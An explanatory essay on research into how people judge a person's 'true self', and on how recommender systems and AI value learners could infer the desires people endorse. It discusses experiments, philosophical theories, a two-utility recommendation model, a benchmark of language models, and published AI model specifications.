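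People also often attribute bad essences to groups they dislike, such as immigrants from a particular region, while attributing a good essence to an individual member of the group. In an online discussion of the work, Radu Umbres gave hatred of Roma and Jews as a counterexample. *Nina Strohminger's response* cites unpublished findings that people become less hostile to members of another group when they think about those members' true selves, but she concedes that people may loathe some groups so much that they see them as bad even at their core.

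### Flattery, comfort and conformity

Two other commentators suspected that belief in a good true self is a form of vanity. Gloria Origgi suggested that it helps people defend their reputations, because someone who has behaved badly can still claim to be good underneath. Ophelia Deroy compared it to how people overrate their own abilities. If either is right, people should see their own true selves as good but have no particular reason to see a stranger's that way. Strohminger replies that people see strangers' true selves as good too.

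Strohminger and colleagues go further and say that people judge their own true selves and other people's to be equally good. Data that Lee and Feldman later collected suggest otherwise, since participants rated their own true selves as better than the average person's. Vanity may therefore strengthen the tendency to see the good side as the real one, but it can't be the main cause.

Comfort is a more promising motive. Strohminger and colleagues consider whether people believe in everyone's goodness because it makes them happier or helps them trust one another. Believing in strangers' goodness could do this as well as believing in one's own. But misanthropes show the tendency as much as anyone, though they seem to gain little trust from it. People also believe that conferences are good deep down, and it is hard to see why anyone would need to believe that.

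The tendency may not be specific to the true self. In *'True self' Journal Club*, Simon Cullen's commentary discusses an experiment in which some seminary students ignored a person in need, while nearly all of those under less pressure offered to help. He points out that if people explain behaviour by asking whether it came from the true self, they should blame the situation for the callousness and credit the students with the kindness. Strohminger reports that in studies she ran with Newman, people preferred to attribute good behaviour to the person whether they were asked about the self or the true self. This counts against the view that judgements about the true self come from a special kind of thinking, although she adds that research on how people explain behaviour has produced very inconsistent results.

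If people were conforming to social norms, they should assign to the true self whatever they think society approves of. Lee and Feldman found only weak correlations with social approval, and none when people chose between the true self and the surface self. The wording may explain that last result, because the researchers defined the surface self as what someone has learned from society, which could lead people to assign socially approved behaviour to it. The political differences are a more serious problem for this explanation. Liberals and conservatives in the same country presumably have similar ideas of what most people approve of, yet each side finds its own values in other people's true selves. They may have different circles of friends in mind, but it is simpler to suppose that they are using their own values.

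Research on psychopathy also supports this simpler view. Strohminger and colleagues report that people with above-average psychopathy scores do not treat morality as the most important trait when judging whether someone is still the same person. The researchers suggest that observers put into the true self whatever they value themselves. Psychopaths don't value goodness much, unlike misanthropes, who value it and are disappointed by how little of it they meet.

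### The benefit of the doubt

Faraci and Shoemaker think people may be making excuses for others. On their hypothesis, people give someone the benefit of the doubt when they can readily explain a bad action by something outside the person's own agency, such as a fit of rage or a terrible upbringing. When they can find no such explanation, they treat the action as fully the person's own. Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that people do this because they believe others are good deep down, though they allow that it is possible.

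They tested reactions to four stories about Tom, a white man and proud racist. In two of the stories, his parents' generation taught him to respect everyone, and he chose racism as an adult. In the other two, he grew up on an isolated island in Louisiana, where people taught him that he had a moral obligation to humiliate anyone who was not white. At 25, he sees a black man fall in the street. In one story of each pair he spits on the man, as his beliefs require, and in the other he goes against his beliefs and helps the man up. The table gives average ratings of blame and praise, out of 7, from 307 participants across the four stories.

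| Tom's upbringing | Blame for spitting | Praise for helping |
|---|---|---|
| Taught respect, chose racism | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Taught racism on the island | 5.5 | 4.9 |

The racist upbringing reduced blame but not praise. Faraci and Shoemaker had earlier argued that someone raised to be racist has to work harder to see what is wrong with spitting on a black man, so he is less to blame for failing and deserves at least as much credit for helping.

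This time they also asked how far Tom's action expressed his true self. The racist upbringing lowered true-self ratings for spitting but not for helping, and a mediation analysis suggested that these ratings explained part of the pattern in praise and blame. This supports the idea that people connect responsibility with the true self. As in the study of Jim and racial equality, though, it is hard to tell whether the true-self judgements influenced praise and blame or the other way round.

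The ratings are also Faraci and Shoemaker's main evidence against a general belief in good true selves. Participants thought the Tom who had chosen racism expressed his true self much more by spitting than by helping. Faraci and Shoemaker write that, for the Tom from the island, people were more likely to see the good action as expressing his true self. But if the four groups were about the same size, the statistics they report imply that spitting scored higher for him as well.

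That result shows that people don't automatically find the true self in whatever is good, but it may have a simple explanation. Every version of Tom is a proud racist, and in the stories where he helps, participants learn that he would usually have spat. One kind act against his settled principles is poor evidence of what he is like deep down. In the stories about Omar, by contrast, the character has given up one way of behaving for another. The difference between blame and praise also proves little, because spitting on someone who has fallen is vile, while helping him up is ordinary decency. Faraci and Shoemaker acknowledge that this may explain the difference, and they doubt that asking participants to compare the two acts would settle the question.

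The hypothesis fits some earlier findings rather well, such as people's readiness to excuse impulsive wrongs but not calm ones, and the large gap between good and bad changes in the story about alcoholism.

This explanation fits the study of misanthropes less well. The stories that De Freitas and colleagues used gave no outside cause for the change, and their rating question didn't mention a surface self, yet good changes still scored higher. Participants might have imagined outside causes, but that would explain the higher scores only if they did so more readily for bad changes than for good ones. A belief in people's underlying goodness is one reason they might.

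Mark's story raises the same difficulty. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that conservatives see his attraction to men as an unruly emotion that has overtaken him, while liberals see his religious belief as a product of his upbringing. But anyone could use either excuse, so if conservatives choose one and liberals the other, their values still influence which side of Mark they excuse.

Some of this leniency may come from the setting. People answering questions on a computer lose nothing by excusing Tom, and Faraci and Shoemaker suspect that the difference in blame between the two upbringings might disappear if participants had to imagine being the man he spat on. They also warn that "blameworthy" is ambiguous. It can mean that an action reflects badly on someone's character, judgement, or regard for other people, and participants may have meant any of the three.

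### Did the chairman harm the environment intentionally?

Faraci and Shoemaker take their other main counterexample from an experiment by Knobe. A company chairman approves a policy without caring that it will affect the environment. People tend to say that he harmed the environment intentionally if the policy harms it, but that he did not help it intentionally if the policy helps. Faraci and Shoemaker argue that if people assumed the chairman was good deep down, they should be more willing to excuse him for the harm.

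In 2010 Sripada had used the idea of a deep self to explain the same results. He distinguished the chairman's immediate aims, which are the same in both stories, from his underlying values. On his account, people infer from the chairman's indifference that he cares little about the environment. Harming it fits those values and helping it does not, so people call only the harm intentional. They are judging whether the outcome matches the chairman's attitudes, and their own disapproval of the harm need not affect that judgment directly. Defenders of the good-true-self tendency can use this explanation to reply that people may start by assuming someone is good and change their minds when he shows that he doesn't care.

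David Rose and colleagues argued in 2012 that the account was unacceptable as it stood. On the developed account, two judgements influence what people say about intention, one about the chairman's underlying attitude and one about how robust that attitude is. Rose and colleagues concluded from their experiments that these judgements did not play this causal role. Even when people's views of the chairman's values match their views of his intentions, they may have first decided that he harmed the environment on purpose and then inferred his values from that.

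If the criticism is right, it is a problem for one explanation of how people use the word "intentionally". Sripada's later theory, on which the deep self consists of cares, is about what makes someone responsible, and it could be true even if nobody uses it when judging the chairman. Participants' judgments that the chairman acted intentionally also aren't direct evidence of what they think of his true self, because saying that he acted intentionally is not the same as saying that he is callous deep down.

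### Is the true self a fiction?

Strohminger and colleagues argue that the true self cannot be a scientific concept, because judgments about it depend on the judge's values and because people refuse to let evidence count against someone's inner goodness. On this argument, nothing in the mind could fit a description that changes with the person giving it and that no behaviour can contradict. The argument takes up only a short passage at the end of their paper. Strohminger later wrote that she and her two coauthors added it at their editor's insistence, and that all three would have preferred to stay agnostic.

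Liberals and conservatives were also less neatly divided over Mark than the argument suggests. According to the figures Faraci and Shoemaker give, 57% of liberals said that only Mark's feelings expressed his true self, and about 30% said that both his feelings and his beliefs did. Among conservatives, about 26% chose only the feelings and about 42% chose both. Roughly two-thirds of conservatives therefore saw the attraction as at least part of who Mark was, although many of them presumably disapproved of it.

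In the reversed story, where Mark's feelings about same-sex couples are negative, 68% of conservatives and 38% of liberals said that only his feelings were his true self. People's values influence their answers but do not fully determine them.

Even if values did determine people's answers, the true self might still be real. Supporters of two football teams may disagree about every foul because of their loyalties, and there can still be a fact about whether a player touched the ball. Sparby, Edelhäuser and Weger (2019), in *The True Self. Critique, Nature, and Method*, make a similar point about people's views of themselves. Someone who values money and claims to be rich is mistaken if he has none, and people might be mistaken about their true selves in the same way. So disagreement does not rule out a true self, but a defender still has to say what the disagreement is about.

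In the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *Is there really no such thing as the true self?*, Brent Strickland suggests that "true self" may refer to the desires and priorities that aim at a meaningful life, whether or not the person is aware of them. People may have many false beliefs about these desires and still be referring to something real, just as the Vikings had a word for lightning even though they thought Thor threw it. Researchers could investigate what makes a life meaningful by asking people or by studying what they regret when they are dying. Strickland cites Bronnie Ware, an Australian nurse who recorded that her patients commonly regretted working too much and spending too little time with friends and family.

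Strickland also tries to explain why the judge's own values influence the judgment. An observer who knows little about another person's deepest moral sense may do best to guess that it resembles her own. That is sensible if she knows nothing about the person, but readers of Mark's story are told what he believes about homosexuality and how he lives by it. Strickland thinks the guess could still be rational, because dying people so often say that they lived against their own values. This doesn't seem to follow, because the regrets Ware heard are mostly about neglecting things that nearly everybody values, so they give an observer little reason to think that Mark secretly disagrees with his church.

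Strohminger is open to a modest version of this proposal. If psychologists set aside what observers say about others, they might find that people's ideas of their own true selves share something, such as a connection with personal values. In that case she would rather drop the phrase "true self", because it suggests a hidden reality that values alone do not supply.

Sparby and colleagues answer the charge that evidence makes no difference by arguing that being hidden doesn't put something beyond science, since microscopes reveal what nobody could see before. They also argue that one good action would disprove the claim that a person is evil in essence, but concede that one could just as well find a capacity for evil in everyone. They therefore suggest thinking of the true self as whatever unifies a person's good and bad actions over a lifetime. This idea is easier to defend, but it gives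 up the everyday idea of a true self. When people say that the benefactor is the real Scrooge, they mean that the miser was not, and a self that unified both would include the miser.

Sparby and colleagues also suggest that people's sense of having a true self could partly constitute it, and they propose that small groups of researchers study their own experience and compare their findings. This might reveal a good deal about how having a true self feels. But it would not help us tell which attitude is really one's own in a case like the unwilling addict's, because he may have a strong sense of being himself both when he swears off heroin and when he goes looking for it.

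### The theories and the reactions that support them

Frankfurt, Watson and Sripada define what is a person's own by facts about that person's mind. A liberal and a conservative could agree on these facts about Mark while disagreeing about homosexuality. Watson's test depends on what Mark judges, and both could agree that he judges homosexuality wrong. Frankfurt's depends on whether he wants his resistance to prevail, which they could find out. Sripada's theory requires more evidence, such as whether he would feel a loss if a pill took the attraction away. Such evidence could show that either of them was wrong about which attitude is Mark's own. The argument that the everyday true self is a fiction therefore does not refute these theories.

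Strohminger says the experiments place the true self in neither first-order nor second-order desire, contrary to what various philosophers had proposed. This seems right as a claim about where people place it, although Mark's belief that homosexuality is wrong is not itself a second-order desire. Frankfurt could accept that claim and reply that he was not reporting popular opinion.

Frankfurt would find it harder to dismiss the experiments altogether. Having a second-order volition is a psychological fact, but the claim that it makes a desire one's own needs an argument. Philosophers often argue for this by describing a case and expecting readers to agree. That is risky, because people responded differently to the two stories about Jim and racial equality, even though the conflicts had the same structure. A reader who sides with whatever is good will agree with Frankfurt that the addict's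 craving is foreign to him and with Arpaly and Schroeder that Huck's concern for Jim is his own, and may never notice that the two theories conflict.

Some cases avoid this weakness. Frankfurt also said that a willing addict's craving is his own, and his theory implies the same about a thief who wants his greed to overcome his pity. Students who read about JoJo, the dictator's son, blamed him to a considerable degree for cruelty that he endorsed. Blaming JoJo or accepting the verdicts on the addict and the thief is better evidence for a theory than reactions to the unwilling addict, because readers' moral approval would favour the opposite judgment. Knobe's example of a student choosing between two subjects is also useful, because moral approval favours neither subject. It supports Sripada over Frankfurt if the student cares about the subject she wishes she did not want.

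Deep-self theories also have support that depends little on reactions to cases. Bratman's policies help explain how people coordinate their plans over many years, and Sripada's cares help explain why someone grieves over one loss but not another. The fact that people judge Mark by their own politics weakens neither explanation. But neither explanation shows by itself that policies or cares make an action attributable to someone.

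Faraci and Shoemaker point out that attributability theorists usually assume that whether an action expresses the deep self has nothing to do with whether it is good. Faraci and Shoemaker's results cast doubt on this assumption, at least as a description of how people think, but support the theorists' view that judgements about the true self go with judgements of responsibility.

A deep-self theorist might answer with the distinction that *Demystifying the Deep Self View* draws between the attitudes that represent a person and their authentic longings. The experimenters' phrase, "the deepest, most essential aspects of his being", seems to be more about authenticity. If people separated the two ideas, we might learn little about responsibility from the experiments. The Tom study suggests that people don't fully separate them, because participants' answers about Tom's true self varied with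 their answers about praise and blame.

### Urges that feel foreign

Gorman supports deep-self theories with a different kind of evidence, from people who describe their own urges as alien. The blogger Abi Flynn has misophonia, a neurological condition in which harmless repetitive sounds cause extreme distress and an urge to lash out. She wrote that it felt like being possessed by "a sudden demon inside me". In *Demystifying the Deep Self View*, Gorman argues that we can explain this without a literal demon, because the urge has bypassed the attitudes that normally produce her actions. On this view, her feeling that she is not the one acting is often accurate.

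The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska distinguishes between whether an attitude is really internal to a person and whether the person regards it as their own. Gorman accepts the distinction, but thinks that when people are not deceiving themselves, regarding an attitude as their own is some evidence that it is.

Several philosophers distrust such reports. Terence Penelhum called it "moral trickery" to say that a desire is not one's own, because the desire exists and belongs to no one else. Arpaly and Schroeder suspect that, in a culture that admires self-control, people who give in to temptation would sooner experience their failure as an intrusion than admit that they chose badly. The experiments give this suspicion some support. In *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, participants more firmly denied truly wanting to do something bad when they imagined themselves in the story than when they read about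 someone else.

Gorman replies that people can also lie about twitches. A man who knocked over a glass on purpose may claim that his arm jerked, but nobody concludes from this that there are no involuntary movements. People who rarely have alien urges may assume that anyone who reports one is making an excuse, because they would be if they said the same thing. They also tend to doubt people with mental health conditions, who have had little part in developing the vocabulary for such experiences and may have to talk of demons for lack of better words.

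This reply works well for someone with a tic, who has no moral reason to disown a blink, but less well for a man who says that his affair came from a desire that wasn't really his. Gorman partly blames earlier deep-self theorists for the confusion, because some of them treated ordinary weakness of will as alienation, which made their theories look like a source of excuses.

Reports of alienation do not show which deep-self theory is correct. Gorman proposes that what makes a kind of attitude internal is that, whenever it moves someone to act, the person approves to some degree of being moved that way. Frankfurt's endorsement, Watson's valuing, Bratman's planning and Sripada's caring would all guarantee this approval, so someone like Flynn could be alienated from her urge on any of their theories.

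But the reports do not simply follow what observers think is good for people. Gorman notes that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to experience their compulsions as alien, whereas some people with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder fully embrace theirs and think constantly checking the oven is a proper way to prevent fires. An observer might regret the checking equally in both cases and want to say that neither person is really like that, but only the person with obsessive-compulsive disorder would agree.

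## Could a value learner work from the desires a person endorses?

A person who checks the oven over and over looks the same from the outside whether they hate the compulsion or approve of it. A value learner that has only people's choices to learn from cannot distinguish the two cases. Many researchers therefore want such systems to look for what people endorse, and several use Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires to explain what they mean.

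### Twelve seconds of video

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, songs or videos to show each user, learn mostly from behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula of the kind social media platforms use to rank posts. The formula gives a post one point for the predicted chance of a like, three for a comment and ten for a share, and adds points for the time the user will probably spend looking. It subtracts points for fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait, but it doesn't include whether the user will be glad to have looked.

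Brown imagines scrolling past one video, x, and stopping for twelve seconds at another, y. He lists six possible explanations:

- He enjoys videos like y and wants more of them.
- The video only caught his eye, and he has no preference between the two kinds.
- It only caught his eye, he thinks such videos a waste of time, and he would rather see videos like x.
- It only caught his eye, he thinks both kinds a waste of time, and he would rather see a third kind.
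- He never watched it, because he had stopped scrolling to listen to his spouse.
- He hate-watched it and does not want to see another.

The platform records the same twelve seconds in every case, but only in the first does he want more videos like y.

A longer record would help with some of these, since a spouse is unlikely to interrupt at the same kind of video every night. But it would not help much to distinguish a man who loves such videos from one who can't resist them and wishes he could, because their records might match for years.

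The same problem arises with the unwilling addict. Many value learners assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually choose what they prefer but sometimes slip. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises the most common version, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the addict buys heroin in fifty weeks of the year and abstains in the other two. The odds are 25 to 1, so the estimate of β times the difference in utility is ln 25, or about 3.2. Under this model, he clearly prefers heroin, and the two weeks in which he managed to resist were mistakes.

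Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a more general result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. Observed behaviour cannot rule out even the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences, and favouring simpler explanations does not solve the problem. A value learner therefore has to start with some assumption about how choices relate to what people want.

Some behaviour is better evidence of endorsement than buying or viewing something. Brown describes an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% of participants set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks. Screen time fell by an average of 22 minutes a day. Setting a limit is a choice about one's own later choices, so it is fairly good evidence of a second-order desire.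 The unwilling addict would leave plenty of similar evidence by booking clinic appointments and asking friends to hold his money. A system could learn a good deal from this evidence, but only if its designers had already decided that a clinic booking should count for more than a purchase.

### A model with two utilities

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, make such a decision explicit. In their model, each item has two values for a given user. Its enrichment, u, is the benefit the user gets from it, and its temptation, v, is its immediate pull, whatever the benefit. The user picks the available option with the highest choice score:

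choice score = λC × u + (1 − λC) × v

The choice weight λC lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that temptation has more influence on what the user picks. Afterwards the user may rate the item, and the rating depends on a feedback score:

feedback score = λF × u + (1 − λF) × v

The model assumes that λF is larger than λC, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it.

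Suppose a man's choice weight is 0.3 and his feedback weight is 0.8, and he can watch any of three things.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Celebrity gossip | 3 | 9 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Science show | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6.2 |

He picks the gossip, although he would give it the lowest rating. A system that knew both scores and both weights could work backwards to the enrichment:

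u = [(1 − λC) × feedback score − (1 − λF) × choice score] ÷ (λF − λC)

For the documentary, this gives (0.7 × 6.8 − 0.2 × 3.8) ÷ 0.5 = 8. If the two weights were equal, the ratings would add no information to the choices, and the formula would divide by zero. A real system would have to estimate the scores and weights from many people's choices and ratings.

Recommending whatever is most enriching can still fail, because the person may not choose it. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight. The best recommendation also depends on what the man in the example would otherwise do. If the alternative is a gambling site with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 8, its choice score is 5.9. He would ignore the documentary and gamble, so the system should offer the science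 show. If the alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 3, its choice score is 4.8. He would watch the science show instead of revising, so the system should offer the documentary, which he will turn down, or nothing.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, for a system with nearly perfect information, the best strategy is to recommend in each round the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for what the user might do instead. In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, this strategy beat recommending by clicks, ratings, enrichment or temptation alone. It also did best in a test based on real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate the users' choices and assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment. Since all the simulated users behaved according to the model, these tests show that the method works if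 the model is right, but not that people's ratings reveal what benefits them.

The model's data could not show this either. Swapping enrichment and temptation throughout, and replacing each weight with one minus that weight, leaves every choice and rating unchanged. Only the assumption that ratings give more weight to enrichment rules out the swapped version. That assumption is reasonable for gossip and documentaries, but if Huckleberry Finn had rated his lie to the slave hunters that night, he would have scored it low, and the system would have classed his friendship with Jim as a temptation.

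Anwar and colleagues deny that their recommender is paternalistic. They describe the decision as being about which of a person's two "selves" to serve, and suggest letting users choose at the start between their system and one that maximises engagement. They expect users to pick theirs, because the self choosing at that point would be the one that takes the longer view. They may well be right, but letting one of the two selves decide isn't a neutral way to settle which of them has authority.

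### Four rules and two cases

The theories of ownership suggest different rules for a value learner. It could help people do what they already tend to do, what they want to be moved to do, what they judge best, or what they care about most. The table shows what a system following each rule would help the unwilling addict and Huck do.

| Rule | The unwilling addict | Huck |
|---|---|---|
| Follow behaviour | Take heroin | Protect Jim |
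| Follow second-order desires | Avoid heroin | Turn Jim in |
| Follow value judgements | Avoid heroin | Turn Jim in |
| Follow cares | Avoid heroin, if he cares more about his health and family | Protect Jim |

Most readers would want the addict to avoid heroin and Huck to protect Jim. Following behaviour gives the wrong answer about the addict, and both rules based on endorsement give the wrong answer about Huck. Small repairs don't help much. The system could trust only sincere, settled endorsement, but Huck sincerely believes he will go to hell for helping Jim. It could follow a feeling that persists despite years of disapproval, but the addict's craving has persisted in the same way.

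The system might instead refuse to help Huck turn Jim in because of what would happen to Jim. This is the right reason to refuse, and it doesn't require the system to know anything about Huck's deep self. But Arpaly's Lynn would rather not be moved by her desires for women. Those desires harm nobody, so considering harm to others doesn't help the system decide what to do. If it followed her second-order desires, it would filter out whatever might remind her of her desires for women.

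Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. He admits that if the services had first asked her what she wanted, she would probably never have seen these recommendations. A system that ignored which desires she endorsed was more useful to her. But Brown also imagines Farah, who regards herself as a progressive Muslim and keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative ones. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, though the posts may reach her because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Like House, she treats the recommendations as evidence about herself, and she has no way to check why she received them.

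The rule about cares handles the addict and Huck best, although simply favouring the morally better side would also have got both right. The rule requires evidence that most systems lack, such as whether someone would grieve if an attachment disappeared. It also has trouble with McConnell's interviewees, who love using heroin and want to recover.

Asking people what they endorse does not avoid these difficulties. If the system asks the addict on Sunday, he will say he wants to stop. As Watson objected to Frankfurt, that is only one more attitude. The system still has to decide how much weight to give it against the purchases. In the two-utility model, this means choosing the weights, and nothing the man says can set them unless the system has already decided how far to believe him.

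There can be good reasons to believe him. He may have been sober when he answered, said the same thing for ten years, and arranged his money to match. But these reasons concern how his answer fits with the rest of his life, which is what Bratman and Sripada emphasise. They would be just as good if he had said only that heroin is ruining him, without mentioning his desires.

### Inferring a value from a series of choices

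A system that can't rely on what people say about their desires might infer their values from their choices. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models tend to do this in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They define deep values as second-order desires in Frankfurt's sense, such as loyalty and justice, and shallow preferences as things people simply want, such as one accent rather than another.

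Each test begins with a series of choices by an imaginary user. In one test, the user chooses between AI tools for reviewing legal contracts. In every choice, the preferred tool avoids harming people and adapts to its users, while the rejected tool corrects its past mistakes and works the same way for everyone. The user might be choosing based on the value (avoiding harm) or the shallow feature (adapting), and both explanations fit the choices equally well.

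The last question separates avoiding harm from adapting. One tool avoids harm but does not adapt, while the other adapts but has a different value, correcting mistakes. The model has to predict which tool the user would choose. Its score is the proportion of predictions that follow the value, in this case avoiding harm, so random guessing would score 0.5.

The nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below chance, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Giving a model forty examples rather than five made almost no difference. When the researchers told the models to follow the deep value, the average rose only to 0.33, and when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, it fell to 0.25. The models often mentioned the shallow features in their reasoning, which may have drawn more attention to those features. Scores varied more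 between values, with tradition (0.51) and universalism (0.42) the highest.

The examples give no reason to prefer one explanation over the other, so a low score is not exactly a mistake. The researchers accept that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction. They also checked the material with human participants, who predicted the expected choice 91% of the time. But those participants had been told which value the user preferred, so this is not a human score on the same task. The models were also accurate when told which values the options embodied, so their difficulty seems to be working out the value from the choices. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

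The test also departs from the definition of a deep value. The researchers took their eleven values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Nothing in the examples suggests that the imaginary user wants to be moved by these values. On Frankfurt's theory, greed could be a thief's deep value, and a preference for formal English could be a deep value for someone who worked hard to learn it and wants to go on preferring it. The benchmark therefore measures whether models respond more to moral features than to features such as style. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether models can detect which values a user endorses.

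### Learning values and reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that value learners should not treat preferences as basic, because a preference only ranks two options and leaves out the reasons. They propose modelling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options using concepts such as health, beauty or honesty, weighs these evaluations against one another as far as possible, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing fails, and the person judges neither that one option is better nor that they are equally good. A system that modelled the addict this way could represent his view of what heroin does to his daughter separately from his failure to act on that view, much as Watson's two systems do.

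A system might also ask what people would prefer if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when someone is mistaken about the facts or has not finished thinking, but not when a person's preferences drift or adapt to an addictive or oppressive environment. In those cases the new preferences need not be better informed than the old ones, and someone addicted to heroin, for example, may already know all about the drug.

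They conclude that a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant, not to satisfy preferences. A good assistant stays uncertain about what the person wants, doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, and recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request. This is sensible and avoids some of the philosophical difficulty. If the addict asks a friend to look after his money, the friend can understand why without a theory of the deep self. But if Huck asked for help turning Jim in, giving his values priority over his request would not help, because the request would come from what he sincerely believes is right.

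In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop this approach by proposing "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value. They object that records of preference mix values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the reason is ambition or pressure from other people. Economists have tried to correct for this by leaving out choices that people make when addicted or misinformed. But Edelman and colleagues point out that deciding what to leave out already requires a view of what is good for people. Even choosing which questions to ask requires some idea of what values are. For example, to find out whether someone values integrity, one has to know that a conflict between honesty and kindness would be revealing.

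Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues devised. A language model interviews people about difficult decisions, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when deciding how to answer her, such as whether a reply was kind or supportive, because asking for a preference would mostly show which side they are on. A criterion counts as a value only if the person does not use it merely as a means to something else.

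An interview like this might do better with Huck than a direct question about right and wrong. He would probably repeat what adults had taught him if someone asked about slavery, but he might talk about Jim if they asked what he noticed while deciding whether to lie. But the method excludes some things people sincerely endorse. Edelman and colleagues list addictions among the signals that a model of value should separate from real values, so it might leave out the high that one of McConnell's interviewees loved. They may be right to exclude it, but they would then be relying on a theory of what makes a life go well rather than on his endorsement. They also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

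### When asking changes the answer

These methods assume that people have values for an interviewer to find. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that asking partly creates the preference it is supposed to measure. They cite experiments in which people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when researchers gave its survival rate than when they gave the equivalent death rate. Stated preferences also depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. An addict might answer differently if a system asked whether he wanted to be free of heroin than if it asked whether he wanted to give up the one thing that calms him.

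The answers may still be people's own. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. When a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer, she thinks about it and comes to want to be a painter. The question may have helped to create this desire, but it would be odd to call it the colleague's. The worry is about who asks. A colleague has little to gain from the lawyer's answer, but a company that questions millions of people can find out which wording produces the answers it wants.

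Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to limit how systems change people. They treat a person's preferences as developing over time and propose several constraints on how a system may influence that. One, which they call reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied at the end of the period with how things went. Another limits how far and how fast the system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have changed under some baseline.

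The man in whom a drug dealer implants a love of heroin shows why Kanwal and Tran need both constraints. He wakes up approving of his new life, so the dealer passes the test of reflective endorsement, but the dealer exceeds the limit on influence by changing him enormously in one night. A system could still satisfy both constraints by doing nothing while an addict slowly gives up resisting, if he would have given up anyway. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing a system's effects with doing nothing is not enough in cases such as addiction, where protecting someone's agency may require stepping in.

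They also want systems to avoid increasing conflict among a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values. The addict could end such a conflict either by losing the craving or by no longer minding it. In their example, a man works longer hours to support his family until the work begins to harm them, and he resolves the conflict by changing the goal to fit the deeper commitment. This is the right advice for him, but if Huck changed his feelings to fit his moral convictions, he would turn Jim in.

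### What a better-informed self would endorse

Perhaps the trouble with Huck's endorsement is that he has heard only one side. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would act on these wishes where they agreed.

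Idealising in this way would probably give the answers that most readers want. A Huck who had heard Jim's whole story and studied the arguments for slavery would have good reason to change his mind, and a better-informed addict would presumably still want to be rid of his craving. But the result depends on how the idealising is done. If Huck spent ten years reflecting with ministers who defended slavery, he might hold the same belief more firmly and with better arguments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also complain that nobody knows how to apply such an abstract principle.

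The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this kind of view in a 2021 essay, *On the Limits of Idealized Values*. He argues that different ways of idealising a person could produce selves who disagree, and that there may be no further fact about which of them has authority. Choosing between these ways of idealising already requires values, so the idealised selves cannot make that choice for us. It is still up to us whether to treat what they would say as advice, or even to defer to one of them.

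The argument matters less where almost any sensible procedure would give the same result, as is probably true for the addict. It matters more for someone like Mark, the evangelical who is attracted to men. One idealised version of Mark might have studied theology for another thirty years, and another might have spent those years in a happy relationship with a man. Both could be well informed and sincere, yet they might give him opposite advice. If a value learner chose between them without telling him, it would be making a decision that Carlsmith thinks only Mark can make.

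### Instructions for deployed models

AI companies have to give their models some guidance on these questions without waiting for philosophers to agree. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company said that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

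Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the first value, faithfulness to human intent, as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". A new subsection of the spec covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out someone's intentions and preferences. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

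Suppose a man tells his assistant in spring that he wants to stop betting on football, then asks it in October for tips on tonight's match. The assistant's memory gives it evidence that Brown's recommender lacks. But both betting and stopping may matter to him, and the assistant could support his agency either by answering the question or by reminding him of what he said. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises many of the spec's new examples because their answers are right for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do when reasons conflict, as they do in this man's case.

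The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models refers to reflection more directly. Claude is meant to consider people's deeper goals and well-being as well as their immediate requests, and whether people who rely on it would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn programming, though some people do.

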